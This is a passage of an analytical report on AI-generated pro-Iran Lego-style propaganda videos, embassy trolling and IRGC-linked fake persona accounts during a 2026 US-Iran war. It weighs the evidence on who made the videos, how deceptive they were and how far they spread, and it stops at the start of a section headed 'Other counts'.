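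Iran's embassy in Tajikistan used religion. After Trump posted an image that appeared to show him as Jesus, it responded with an AI-made video in which Jesus slaps Trump into a pit of fire. Sikora and Bodnar report that the video drew over 24.1 million views, more than any other embassy post in the first 50 days of the war.

Of all the clips, this one comes closest to aiming only at dividing Americans. Nothing in the scene concerns Iran or the war, and a Christian who voted for Trump can enjoy it without taking Tehran's side. The choice also makes some sense for an Islamic republic, because Muslims honour Jesus as a prophet. But the view count does not show how many of Trump's Christian voters watched it, and people who already disliked Trump had good reason to share it.

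"One Vengeance for All", which Explosive Media released on 29 March, draws on arguments about American history. Al Jazeera describes missiles dedicated to victims of American actions, including Native Americans, survivors of abuse by American soldiers at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, and the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. Statues of Trump and Netanyahu then collapse.

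Americans disagree sharply about how much guilt their country bears for such things, so the video has some power to divide them, but its main purpose seems to be persuasion. The Middle East Institute, NUS says that the Lego clips get their moral force from a timeline of Western violence that runs from the atomic bombs of the Second World War to repeated invasions. Iran's missiles are presented as retribution on behalf of all the victims. The wrongs in the video are real, but they do not entitle the Iranian government to speak for the victims, and many Americans who are ashamed of Abu Ghraib would not want anyone to fire missiles in retaliation for it.

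Other clips use symbols of the American left. In RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*, the analyst Max Lesser mentions references to Black Lives Matter protests and even rainbow imagery, "even though Iran is an extremely anti-gay country". Lesser works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favours a hard line on Tehran, but the contradiction is clear, since Iranian law punishes gay sex with flogging or death. An American viewer who knew this would probably find the rainbow insulting, but the makers seem to have counted on most viewers not knowing or not thinking about it.

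Lesser sums up the approach as "You're anti-Trump? We're anti-Trump too." The makers present themselves as the viewer's allies. This isn't quite an argument for Iran or an attack on other Americans, but it may make viewers less inclined to question what the makers say next.

### Messages to ordinary Americans

Several items were addressed directly to the American public. One Lego video from March ended with text thanking viewers for their attention, signed "The People of Iran". The signature is misleading, because the war's internet blackout kept most Iranians offline. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab said in LAist's *Iran's propaganda machine trolls Trump* (2026) that Americans were not used to messages aimed at them from a country the United States was bombing.

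On 1 April Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, posted an open letter to the American people on X, hours before Trump was due to speak about the war. *Iran president Pezeshkian issues public letter to US public condemning US aggression* (Aris, 2026) includes the full text. The letter contains no jokes or pop culture references, and the three aims are easy to see in it.

Much of it is persuasion. Pezeshkian says that Iran has never started a war in its modern history and that its attacks are self-defence. He dates the hostility between the two countries to 1953, when the United States helped overthrow Iran's government, and cites rising literacy as proof that sanctions have failed. He does not mention the Americans whom Iranian militants held hostage in Tehran from 1979 to 1981, or the armed groups that Iran has sponsored in other countries.

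He appeals to shared interests by asking "which of the American people's interests" the war serves, and insists that Iranians distinguish between governments and their peoples. The videos fit this distinction poorly, since the tiny Lego coffins that RTÉ mentions, draped in the Stars and Stripes, hold soldiers rather than politicians.

The divisive part of Pezeshkian's open letter comes near the end, where he asks whether Israel means to fight Iran "to the last American soldier and the last American taxpayer dollar", and whether "America First" is still a priority in Washington. Trump had already rejected the charge that Israel pulled him into the war, saying on 3 March, "I might have forced Israel's hand" (Lee, 2026, *Iranian President Pens Open Letter to American People*).

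Aris thinks the letter was "calibrated" to stoke dissent before the November midterm elections. That is a reasonable guess, but a president whose country is under attack would want to address the attacker's voters in any year.

On 2 May Explosive Media made a similar appeal in a Lego video. According to Common Dreams, the video showed how war affected daily life in both countries and tried to build solidarity between Iranians and Americans who wanted the fighting to end. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a think tank that argues for military restraint, said the makers had designed the music, lyrics and imagery to appeal to disillusioned Americans. Lesser describes a Lego video, perhaps the same one, in which an Iranian man talks with an anti-Trump liberal in Portland, Oregon.

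A plea for peace between Iranians and Americans can still divide Americans from one another if it shows only one of their political camps. An Iranian talking to a liberal in Portland invites sympathy from people who identify with the liberal. If the makers had wanted the widest possible opposition to the war, they could have added a Trump voter with a son in the army.

### Dissent that began at home

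Lee reports that most Americans disapproved of the war from the beginning, and CSIS cites a poll in which 61% did, so opposition to the war did not depend on Iranian propaganda. Bajoghli observed that the video makers joined conversations already under way. In the article carried by To Vima, she adds that they found they could go viral if they were funny and clever enough. Lesser says that sympathetic Americans were apparently also telling the makers what to put in their next video.

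One example is the No Kings movement against Trump's second term, which held large demonstrations in 2025, before the war, and again on 28 March. Within two days, the Russian broadcaster RT shared an Explosive Media video that showed the crowds. According to NewsX, the video shows Trump sitting in his office while protesters outside hold banners reading "Stop the War". In RT's caption, Iran dares a bandaged Trump to "come closer" and invade Kharg Island, the country's main oil terminal. Some No Kings protesters reportedly used the clips' anti-Trump imagery in their own demonstrations.

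The makers of the propaganda used the protest crowds to make Trump look isolated, and protesters used their pictures because they were funny, but this does not make the protests Iranian. Tabriz reports that Press TV, Iran's English-language state channel, also quotes American critics of the war such as Tucker Carlson and Joe Kent, who had formed their opinions independently of it.

Calling such opinions a foreign wedge can therefore do harm, because it lets supporters of the war dismiss their opponents without answering them and may frighten some people into silence. The CSIS categories carry this risk. They group the complaint that war spending takes money from healthcare, an ordinary position in any democracy, with a false story about the president's son. Whether the complaint is right depends on the budget, regardless of whether an Iranian account repeats it.

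A government can inflame a quarrel that it did not start, so the objection does not show that foreign amplification is harmless. Readers have good reason to want to know when a government is trying to do this, but the evidence has to come from an account's conduct rather than its opposition to the war. Such evidence could be a hidden owner, coordinated posting or an invented identity, like the fake journalists Langmoen describes in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. The embassy in Tajikistan posted its Jesus video under Iran's own name, so viewers could judge the source for themselves. CSIS has not established who runs the 19 Bluesky accounts, and some may belong to Americans who meant what they posted.

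## Who makes the videos: state, contractor or volunteer

Several makers of Lego-style videos have given interviews, so outsiders know more about them than about the owners of those Bluesky accounts. But much of this information comes from the makers themselves, and the best-known group has changed its story.

A maker can have four kinds of relation to a government, and each needs its own evidence.

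| Relation | What it means | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the government | State employees make the videos or officials direct the work | Ownership records, a state budget, orders |
| Paid by the government | An outside maker accepts money or commissions | A contract, a payment, the maker's admission |
| Tolerated and amplified | Officials let the maker work and help spread the results | Privileges that officials could withdraw, reposts by state accounts |
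| Independent and reused | Government accounts share the work of someone who has no dealings with them | An earlier source for the video, no sign of contact |

A video maker can fit more than one category. A studio might sell one film to a ministry and make the next out of conviction. Independence is the hardest to establish because nobody can prove there was never any contact, so usually the most anyone can say is that a maker has no known tie to the state.

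### Explosive Media's changing account of itself

Explosive Media opened its Telegram and Instagram channels on 25 June 2025, according to RRM Canada. In early April 2026, after the Lego videos made the group famous, an unnamed representative described it to The New Yorker as a "student-led media team with a background in social activism". He called it "totally independent" and denied any link to the government, the military or state television. Word In Black, which quotes the interview, reports that he asked for anonymity because he feared the US government might target the team.

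The group told the Associated Press much the same and denied having any income. "We don't even receive any funding," it wrote in a Telegram message that McNeil quoted on 9 April. It said its members were friends who volunteered and paid for their own internet.

A few days later the BBC released an interview with a representative who goes by "Mr Explosive". He at first denied working for the Iranian government, then admitted under questioning that it was a "customer", according to The Jerusalem Post. EBU reports that the government had commissioned the team for several projects. Mr Explosive also said it was "honorable to work for the homeland".

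The admission deserves more weight than the denials, because it damaged the group's reputation for independence and he had no obvious reason to invent it. It is hard to reconcile with the statement to the Associated Press, since a customer normally pays. The group may have made the Lego videos for free and sold the government something else, but nobody has published a contract, a price or a list of the commissioned projects. RTÉ reports that Mr Explosive told the BBC the group was still editorially independent. Even if no official reads the scripts, a small team in Tehran would have good reason not to offend such a customer.

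The Wall Street Journal report in To Vima says the group appears to have "a degree of financial help from the government". This fits the admission, but the article gives no amount or source.

The group has since mentioned other income. RRM Canada says the group presents itself as an outlet that relies on cryptocurrency donations from its audience. In an interview that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN posted on 30 November, Mr Explosive again said the government did not run the group, and said it earned money from music sales and licensing. The Persian-language site Gooya News (2026) reports that he also claimed a member of the US military gives the group part of his monthly pay. The music income is plausible, since the group has accounts on Spotify and SoundCloud. There is no evidence for the donor, and the group might have invented him because a story about an American soldier funding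 Iranian videos would serve its propaganda.

Mr Explosive's politics are close to the government's. He told the BBC that the protests across Iran from December 2025 to February 2026 were a "Trump-funded coup". RTÉ cites a UN estimate that government forces killed thousands of people in response to the protests. Calling them a coup suggests that he believes in the cause, though a contractor who wanted more work might say the same.

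### Reposts by state media

Graphika traced one early video to Explosive Media's Telegram channel. The video shows a Lego Trump waking in a cold sweat while Iran attacks American warships. Within an hour, Tasnim, an Iranian news agency affiliated with the IRGC, and Russia's RT had reposted it. RT's post drew 850,000 views on X.

The trace is good evidence of where the video first appeared and who helped spread it, but weaker evidence of coordination. The channel was public, so an editor who followed it could have noticed the video and reposted it within an hour. RT was as quick as Tasnim, and nobody concludes from that that Moscow runs Explosive Media. Stronger evidence would be a state outlet publishing a video before the group did, or having a clean copy that nobody else could download.

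State support has continued. In April, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, complained on X that YouTube had closed the group's channel, which he called "independent" and said had grown "organically". EBU points out that he did not mention his government was a client. On 2 December, Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) celebrated the group's appearance in a reference book. This too is evidence only of amplification, because a broadcaster can praise a studio it doesn't control.

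The amplification mattered most at the beginning. RRM Canada estimates that accounts in Russia or Iran supplied less than 5% of the views in March. This figure is only a rough guide to the state's role because it classifies accounts by location and leaves out Iranian embassies abroad.

### What internet access proves

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS gave another argument for a government tie. She told McNeil that anyone with enough bandwidth to generate and upload such videos during the blackout was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime".

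Explosive Media said it was producing and uploading from inside Iran, where the authorities allowed only selected, pro-government people and companies online. If both are true, the authorities probably selected Explosive Media. The team could have used a smuggled satellite terminal or sent its files to a friend abroad, but Mr Explosive told the BBC that he used "journalist internet" granted by the government. EBU says his description matches reports from NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet shutdowns.

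Access therefore proves that officials permitted the connection, and it gives them leverage because they can cut it off. It does not show that they wrote the scripts, chose the targets or paid for the work. Alimardani's phrase "unofficially cooperating" can cover a team that has only permission, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the government makes the videos.

RTÉ similarly argues that the group could not have lasted this long without the government's "support". The Iranian authorities silence media they dislike, so the group's survival shows that they tolerate it. "Support" is a stronger claim, and the commissions are better evidence for it.

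According to McNeil, Alimardani also considered the animations' sophistication a sign of government ties. That argument is less convincing because one person can now produce such work. The Daily Beast describes a satirist called Ponder who makes Lego-style music videos mocking Trump's officials, including the FBI director, Kash Patel. Ponder says he has made more than 300 AI music videos, in Lego and other styles. The article mentions no Iranian connection.

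### The Canadian case for a link to Saeed Jalili

RRM Canada goes further than the other analysts and considers Explosive Media "likely linked" to a specific official, Saeed Jalili. Jalili is the supreme leader's representative on Iran's Supreme National Security Council and lost the 2024 presidential election.

The case rests on one man, a presenter who appears in more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos on Telegram, starting with its earliest posts. The National (2026) describes the group's 2025 output as mostly commentary by a young Iranian, perhaps the presenter. In March 2026, Explosive Media's Instagram account listed a man who strongly resembles the presenter as a collaborator on a Lego-style video, a credit Instagram adds only if the person accepts it. RRM Canada found that the same man had worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 campaign and had continued to appear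 on Jalili's accounts.

RRM Canada says that in June 2025, the month Explosive Media opened, the man appeared on Jalili's Telegram account and told people to follow him at the new outlet. This would be the most important step, because it would mean a senior official's account helped launch the outlet. But the posts RRM Canada cites for this claim are from December 2024 and January 2025, before the outlet existed. The endnotes may point to the wrong posts, but the claim is unproven until someone produces the right one.

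The rest of the evidence makes a personal connection to Jalili's circle likely. It does not show that Jalili directed or financed the group, and people who worked on a losing campaign often take their skills elsewhere. RRM Canada overstates its findings when it says in its summary that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, because the evidence is about one collaborator's career.

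Even less evidence supports calling the group an arm of the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* describes it as "IRGC-linked", but as evidence offers only an accusation by Loomer, a right-wing American activist, and the "customer" admission, which did not mention the IRGC. Tasnim's repost does connect the group to an IRGC-affiliated outlet, but only as a distributor.

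On present evidence, Explosive Media is a contractor for some projects, and the Iranian authorities tolerate and amplify the rest of its work. Nobody has shown that it is part of the state.

### The state's own video

The Revayat-e Fath Institute is the clearest example of a state-run producer. It released the campaign's first video, the one with the Epstein folder. We Got This Covered reports that the video aired on Iranian state media and gives its title as "Narrative of Victory". That is a translation of "Revayat-e Fath", so the site may have mistaken the producer's name for the title.

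Viewers can easily confuse this video with the work of Explosive Media, a contractor. RRM Canada reproduces a TikTok post by the British channel GB News captioned "Iran state TV releases Lego animated propaganda video", but attributes the clip to Explosive Media. Either GB News or RRM Canada has misidentified the maker.

### PersiaBoi and the nurse from Milwaukee

In July 2026 the New York Post reported that Mahdi Hemmat, a nurse from Milwaukee, was behind viral Lego-style videos praising Iran. The Israeli site mako (2026) relayed the story on 19 July and identified his Instagram account as @persiaboihemmat. The story is therefore about PersiaBoi, whose "Puppet Strings" the embassy in South Africa had called a masterpiece, and not about Explosive Media.

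According to mako, Hemmat is 37, presents himself as Iranian-American and calls himself a "Lego journalist". Until the previous year he worked as a nurse transporting newborns at a Milwaukee hospital. The headline of NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) calls him "the author" of the Iranian Lego-style propaganda videos, as if he had made them all.

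Hemmat had not hidden his work. RT's *Iran winning information war* (2026) named him on 13 April, described him as an Iranian-American Lego cartoonist and called him "one of several artists" making such clips. He told RT that his videos were based on "verifiable events" and that Iran's strategy was "brilliant". Either an admirer or someone paid by Tehran could have said this. Neither RT's article nor NEWSru.co.il's summary of the Post's story mentions payment from Iran or work for Explosive Media, and the summary includes no reply from Hemmat to the Post.

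Hemmat is therefore best described as a volunteer. An embassy promoted his work, but he has no known tie to the Iranian government. If he made the videos in the United States, he did not need the government's permission to go online, so the argument from internet access does not apply to him.

The two makers are harder to tell apart because they cover similar subjects. The Jerusalem Post found a video on Explosive Media's Telegram channel about the death of Senator Lindsey Graham in July, in which a medic ticks Graham's name off a list and the next name is "Laura". The newspaper relies on Laura Loomer's word that the group also made a video called "Bullseye Loomer". But mako says Hemmat made a video that puts crosshairs on Loomer's head, as well as a separate song about Graham. Both makers may have produced a video about Loomer, or she may have blamed the wrong one.

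Accounts of the campaign list Southern Punk among the makers of Lego-style videos, but without evidence of its owner, location or income, it cannot be placed in any of the four groups.

The Lego style is not enough to establish whether a state, contractor or volunteer made a video. RRM Canada has found a growing number of copycats, and the Pakistani outlet Nukta Media made its own version before the Islamabad talks in April.

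### The "Blockade" song

One of the most popular videos an embassy posted was not Iranian. In April the embassy in South Africa shared an AI-made music video in which Trump, with a mullet, sings about closing the Strait of Hormuz. The tune is "Voyage, voyage", a 1980s hit by the French singer Desireless, and the lyrics include "I thought this was easy-peasy". The embassy's caption introduced it as "today's popular music", according to NDTV's *Trump AI Video*. Euronews (2026) reported that the post had 8.6 million views by 15 April.

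The author was Snicklink, a German who makes AI comedy. EBU includes the song among works by third parties with no links to the Iranian regime. Snicklink replied to the embassy with another AI skit, in which Trump complains, "You people are not supposed to publish my video." Though a joke, the reply suggests that the embassy had not asked him first.

RTÉ nevertheless used the song as an example of a wave of content "apparently produced in Iran". Most people saw the song under an Iranian embassy's name, so the mistake is understandable, but it made Iran's own producers look more talented than they were.

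### What "Iran's propaganda" can mean

Calling a video "Iranian propaganda" can mean that Iran made it, paid for it or published it. All three uses can be fair, but a writer should say which one applies. Iran made the Revayat-e Fath video. It paid for some of Explosive Media's work, although nobody outside the group and its customer knows which videos. "Blockade" became Iranian propaganda only when the embassy posted it, and this did not make Snicklink an Iranian propagandist.

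"Pro-Iran" is the safer term when nobody has identified a video's maker or shown a tie to the Iranian state, because it describes only the video's message. The term fits Hemmat's videos but not "Blockade", which mocks Trump without praising Tehran.

An embassy is responsible for what it publishes, whoever made it. In April, Iran's embassy in Thailand posted a mock campaign logo that read "Trump $20.28 per gallon" in place of "Trump 2028", with the caption "Are you ready folks?" EBU found that the same image had circulated on American social media in March. The embassy had turned a complaint about petrol prices into a government's wartime message.

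## Trolling, propaganda or disinformation

People may disagree about what to call a clip even when they all know who published it. On 16 March Trump called Iran "a country based on disinformation", according to Tuquero (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Jessica Brandt rejects that word for the satire. "It's trolling," she wrote in an essay that DT Next reprinted. "No one is being deceived because deception isn't the point." Her argument that tools built to catch deepfakes cannot counter open jokes depends on this distinction between trolling and disinformation.

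### What the names imply

"Trolling" describes how someone behaves and leaves open whether they are lying. When NPR asked about Iran's memes in March, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly objected that it was using the word for "terrorist regime propaganda", LAist reports. A post can be both trolling and propaganda, since a government can ridicule its enemy to win support for its cause. But Kelly has a point that "trolling" makes a state's wartime propaganda sound trivial.

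The Institute for Strategic Dialogue calls the embassies' style "shitposting", a word that implies little effort as well as provocation. The term fits a one-line embassy reply much better than a two-minute animation with its own rap soundtrack.

"Slopaganda" became Oxford's Word of the Year on 1 December 2026. *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (Oxford University Press, 2026) defines it as "low-quality propaganda produced using generative artificial intelligence" that spreads widely online. Emma Briant objects that the word is too weak for "highly sophisticated" material. Her objection applies directly to this definition but less to the original one, because Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard called the material "unwanted", not low-quality.

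Their paper also distinguishes disinformation from misinformation, which misleads people whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Propaganda may use neither, since true information can also steer people's attention.

The maker of an obviously artificial picture may be neither harmless nor careless. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of political uses of AI in India and Taiwan, found that the Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, not deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

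### Three questions

A post can mislead people by passing off a fake image as real, hiding who published it or making a false claim about events. It helps to check for each of these separately.

| Item | Image poses as real | Source hidden | Underlying claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We've lost the keys" and the replies | No | No | No |
| Lego graveyard of American ships | No | Unclear | Yes, if meant literally |
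| Lego capture of an American airman | No | Partly | Yes, according to US officials |
| Videos of weeping US soldiers | Yes | Usually | Yes, the soldiers do not exist |
| Bloody backpack, embassy in Austria | Yes | No | No, children did die |
| False British, Irish and American personas | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| White House film montage | No | No | Yes, if meant literally |

The answers do not reveal intent, so they cannot by themselves separate disinformation from misinformation.

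The exchange between Iranian embassies about the keys to the Strait of Hormuz was not disinformation. The embassies in Zimbabwe, South Africa and Bulgaria posted under their own names, used no fake images and could not have expected anyone to believe that the strait has keys. The embassy in Bulgaria came closest to making a factual claim when it referred to "Epstein's friends", but Trump did know Epstein.

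The exchange was not politically neutral, even if the answers to all three questions are harmless. It turned the closure of a major oil route into a joke about lost keys, which drew attention away from the people the closure hurt. Sikora and Bodnar go further and say that Iran's new style has helped internet users forget, or at least ignore, the country's human rights abuses, but their engagement figures do not measure what people remember about Iran.

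### Sunken ships and a captured airman

The Lego-style video "Khamenei again" shows a graveyard of American ships that viewers would not mistake for real footage. The scene can be read as a boast predicting how the war will end. If it is read as a report of what Iran had already done, it is very hard to believe, because PolitiFact counted 13 American service members killed by 15 April, and the loss of a single large warship could have killed many more.

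New Lines Magazine argues that many people who share such videos hope Iran is winning, without necessarily thinking it is, and respond to an "emotional truth". This explanation is plausible for a video of a graveyard of toy ships, but less so for a cartoon about a particular event.

One Explosive Media clip shows Iranian forces capturing an American airman whose jet they had shot down. US officials say special forces rescued him on 4 April. When the BBC challenged the group's representative, Mr Explosive, he suggested that there had been no lost pilot, which contradicts his own video, and that the Americans had come to steal uranium.

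An American TikTok influencer nevertheless told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had broken the story of a secret uranium mission. She almost certainly knew the plastic figures weren't real, but she trusted the makers' account of the war and passed it on as news. This one documented case contradicts Brandt's statement that no one is being deceived, though it does not show how many viewers believed the story.

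The makers also exaggerate damage. According to the BBC, their clips show Iranian missiles destroying recognisable power stations, airports and industrial sites in the Gulf, most of which had suffered only limited damage. Viewers may know that the toy-brick scenes are invented and still believe that the real sites were destroyed.

Explosive Media was also slow to admit that the Iranian government was a customer. Brandt mentions the admission in her Council on Foreign Relations article, where she uses the more careful phrase "not fundamentally deceptive". That phrase fairly describes most of the embassy jokes, but it is too generous to the airman clip.

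### Fakes that look like footage

Brandt limits her claim to satire. In the same essay, she says that AI-made pictures of ruined buildings and demoralised soldiers flooded social networks in the first weeks of the war, although the attacks had never happened and the soldiers did not exist. *AI-Generated Videos Shared As US Military Setback Against Iran* (Das, 2026) examined two realistic videos that people had shared as genuine. One showed an attack on a US Navy vessel, and the other showed a child mourning before a soldier's coffin. The ship video has much the same message as the Lego graveyard, but a viewer could mistake it for evidence of a real attack.

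Videos of crying soldiers were especially common. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-made service members. Their fake military videos had 29.6 million views in total. In one, a soaked woman in the snow tells her parents that she is standing her ground, then asks whether she has earned a follow. In another, posted on 12 April, a soldier says it is almost Christmas. Some of the videos were labelled as AI-generated, but commenters still seemed to think the soldiers were real.

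The article does not trace these accounts to Iran. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, thinks many of them are run to make money, since an account with enough followers can sell things or send people to fraudulent websites.

Other people could then use such a clip for politics. On 4 April, a post on X showed a tearful woman in uniform and quoted her as saying "I don't want this war… I want peace" (Tuquero, 2026, *Does this video show a US soldier crying*). In the lines PolitiFact transcribed from the video, she says she misses her family but is "still here, serving my country". Whoever wrote the caption may have turned a homesick soldier into an opponent of the war. One post of the video had 4.4 million views.

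Iranian officials and state media also published realistic fakes under their own names. On 28 February the embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack and linked it to the real strike on the school in Minab. If the embassy knew the picture was artificial, the post was disinformation. If it had copied the picture in good faith, the post was misinformation, though a government has little excuse for not checking. On the same day the state-controlled *Tehran Times* posted an AI-generated image that it said showed an American radar in Qatar after an Iranian strike.

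Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told PolitiFact that Iran had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery" and so helped people who deny the bombing. Some people dismissed a genuine photograph of the Minab burial site as fake.

In April, the embassy in Austria also made a harmless joke about keeping under-18s away from Trump's rhetoric. It published that joke and a fake photograph within six weeks of each other, so it makes more sense to judge each post separately than to call the embassies trolls or liars.

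### Invented Scots and Texans

Covert work continued alongside the open mockery. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that they say are affiliated with the IRGC. Some posted in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile, while others posted in English and claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland.

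Most of the profile pictures were stolen or AI-generated, and most of the personas were women. The Irish personas included supposed converts to Islam, according to The Jerusalem Post. Before the war, the accounts joined local arguments. The Scottish and English personas supported Scottish independence, the Irish personas wanted a united Ireland, and some Spanish-language personas attacked American immigration raids. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) cites Ella Murray as saying that real Scottish and Irish people talked to the accounts.

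Within 24 hours of the first strikes, the accounts began posting Iranian war propaganda. They praised Khamenei, published footage of Iranian attacks and shared AI-generated images that they presented as ruined American bases. Murray said the accounts used the same footage and hashtags. One supposedly British account copied another's post and accidentally left a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag. The character suggests that someone used a Persian keyboard, but not that they worked for the IRGC. The shared material and sudden change of subject are better evidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts.

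Much of what these personas wrote before the war was ordinary opinion. A real Scot could have posted the same words about independence without misleading anyone. The personas deceived readers by posing as locals, which also made their opinions look more common than they were. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told PolitiFact that Iran's clandestine material is "covertly placed, but it is rarely wholly invented", and that this is a different problem from disinformation as most people understand it.

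Coda Story argues that Iran still runs fake accounts but that "it isn't where the action is", because the clips that went viral "celebrate their own artificiality". This is probably right about public attention, but the article does not count either kind of material, and a false persona works best when nobody notices it.

### The White House's own videos

The American government also made war videos. On 4 March the White House posted a one-minute clip that opens with the game *Call of Duty* and cuts to real missile strikes on Iran. It soon passed 48 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Uses Call of Duty 'Killstreak' Footage to Promote Iran Strikes* (2026). The next day's video, "Justice the American Way", mixed footage of strikes with heroes from *Braveheart*, *Gladiator* and *Top Gun: Maverick*. The Times of Israel's *Lights, camera, airstrike* reports that Ben Stiller demanded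 the removal of a clip from his film *Tropic Thunder* and wrote, "War is not a movie." Another montage showed SpongeBob asking, "You wanna see me do it again?" between explosions, according to The Republic.

The White House published these videos under its own name and made entertainment out of real strikes, whereas the Lego makers invented their explosions. *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage* (Stoddart, 2026) notes that "Justice the American Way" ends with the words "flawless victory" from the game *Mortal Kombat*. In the game, the phrase means that the winner took no damage. Taken literally, it is as false as the graveyard of ships, because 13 Americans had died in the war by mid-April.

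In *AI-generated Lego videos and Trump's poo-bombing*, Alfano and Klincewicz treat both governments as producers of slopaganda. The word fits the AI video of Trump dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet, but it fits the film montages poorly because they were mostly existing film clips and military footage.

The White House has also used "meme" to excuse a deception. In January it shared footage of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minneapolis activist, altered to darken her skin and make her appear to sob. She had been calm, according to Coda Story. When reporters asked about the alteration, the deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, replied, "The memes will continue." The footage was not a meme, because viewers had no reason to read it as a joke.

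Whitney Phillips, who teaches media ethics at the University of Oregon, told NPR that trolling had moved from online communities to the centre of world politics with Trump's rise. "This is the language in which Trump speaks", she said, and other leaders now use it to address him. The IRGC spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari repeated Trump's catchphrases almost word for word, telling him "you are fired" and thanking him for his attention to this matter.

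Her view explains the tone well, but it doesn't mean that the White House montages caused the Iranian campaign, since Revayat-e Fath had released its Lego-style video shortly after the first strikes. NPR says only that Iranian output accelerated after an American video that mixed football tackles with missile strikes.

The two governments also aimed at different audiences. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026) argues that Trump's videos rouse a shrinking base, while Iran's speak to the wider American public. Experts in Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026) similarly say that the White House was mainly addressing young men. Darren Linvill told RTÉ that the White House's videos resembled a continuation of a domestic political campaign, whereas Iran was fighting "a global war". The White House kept to its approach when strikes resumed in July.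 Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026) reports that Trump posted several videos of explosions across Iran.

404 Media's contrast is useful but oversimplified. Its claim that Trump's material was not spreading is hard to reconcile with the *Call of Duty* clip's 48 million views, although some of those viewers were surely appalled. Iran also had a base to rouse. At a state-run religious rally in central Tehran on 29 April, children played in front of an animation showing an effigy of Trump and the coffins of American soldiers.

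## Reach and influence: did the campaign win Americans over?

The *Call of Duty* clip's 48 million views do not show how many people came to support the White House, and view counts for the Iranian material have the same limit. For a clip to win an American over, a platform has to display it, and the American has to watch it, usually like it, and think differently afterwards. Researchers have counted displays and likes in detail, but they know little about how many viewers were American, and nobody has directly measured whether the clips changed anyone's mind.

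The posts drew far fewer likes than views. "We've lost the keys," the joke from the embassy in Zimbabwe, had 6.9 million views and about 93,000 likes, or one like for every 74 views, according to Sikora and Bodnar. The "Blockade" song had 8.8 million views and 58,000 likes. Even a like may mean only that someone found the post funny.

### Iranian officials' accounts on X

For ISD, Sikora and Bodnar tracked about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian diplomats and government figures. They compared the 50 days before the war with its first 50 days, which ended on 18 April. The averages per post in the table are calculated from their totals.

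| Measure | 50 days before the war | First 50 days of the war | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | 3.8 times |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | 16 times |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million | 33 times |
| Comments | 191,000 | 870,000 | 4.6 times |
| Shares | 4.3 million | 76 million | 18 times |
| Views per post | about 5,200 | 22,400 | 4.3 times |
| Likes per post | 63 | 550 | 8.7 times |
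| Comments per post | 18 | 22 | 1.2 times |

ISD describes the growth in views as 14-fold, but its totals show a 16-fold increase. Part of that growth came because the accounts posted more. If each post had drawn only as many views as before, 40,000 posts would have brought in about 210 million views. The rest came from a fourfold rise in average views per post. Likes rose faster than views, which suggests that people enjoyed the wartime posts more. Comments per post hardly changed, even though the average post reached a much larger audience.

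The totals also include posts that were not jokes. Six accounts each drew more likes in those 50 days than all 150 had drawn before the war, including those of Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and parliament speaker Mohammad-Bagher Ghalibaf. People follow a foreign minister during a war to find out what his government will do next.

Sikora and Bodnar say that the war alone cannot explain the increase, and they are probably right about the embassies. The embassy in South Africa grew from roughly 4,000 followers to more than 150,000, and the one in Zimbabwe gained over 71,000 in the week after its jokes about the keys and Trump's deadline. Few people abroad would normally follow either embassy. But ISD did not compare joking posts with serious ones from the same accounts, so its figures don't show how much of the increase came from the humour and how much from the war.

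### Why shares outnumber likes

The 76 million shares are hard to believe. X users usually like posts far more often than they share them, and the most successful Iranian posts fit this pattern: the most-liked had 216,000 likes, and the most-shared, a different post, had 46,000 shares. In ISD's separate study of two pro-Iran networks, posts had about 16 million likes and 3.5 million reposts. Yet the officials' accounts supposedly had more than three shares for every like, and an even higher ratio before the war.

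Only 200 of the officials' wartime posts reached a million views. If each had matched the record of 46,000 shares, they would have contributed 9.2 million shares in total. Less popular posts would have had to supply the other 67 million.

Double counting is a likely explanation. When an account reposts a message, X's data for the repost can include the original's share count but none of its likes. Suppose Araghchi writes a post that gets 5,000 shares, ten of them from embassies. A researcher who adds up the figures for the post and its ten embassy reposts will record 55,000 shares but count the likes only once.

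Reposts made up 44% of the missions' activity, and Araghchi was among the people they reposted most, according to *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran. Sikora and Bodnar do not discuss the discrepancy, so double counting is only a guess. The views and likes are safer to use than the shares.

### Other counts

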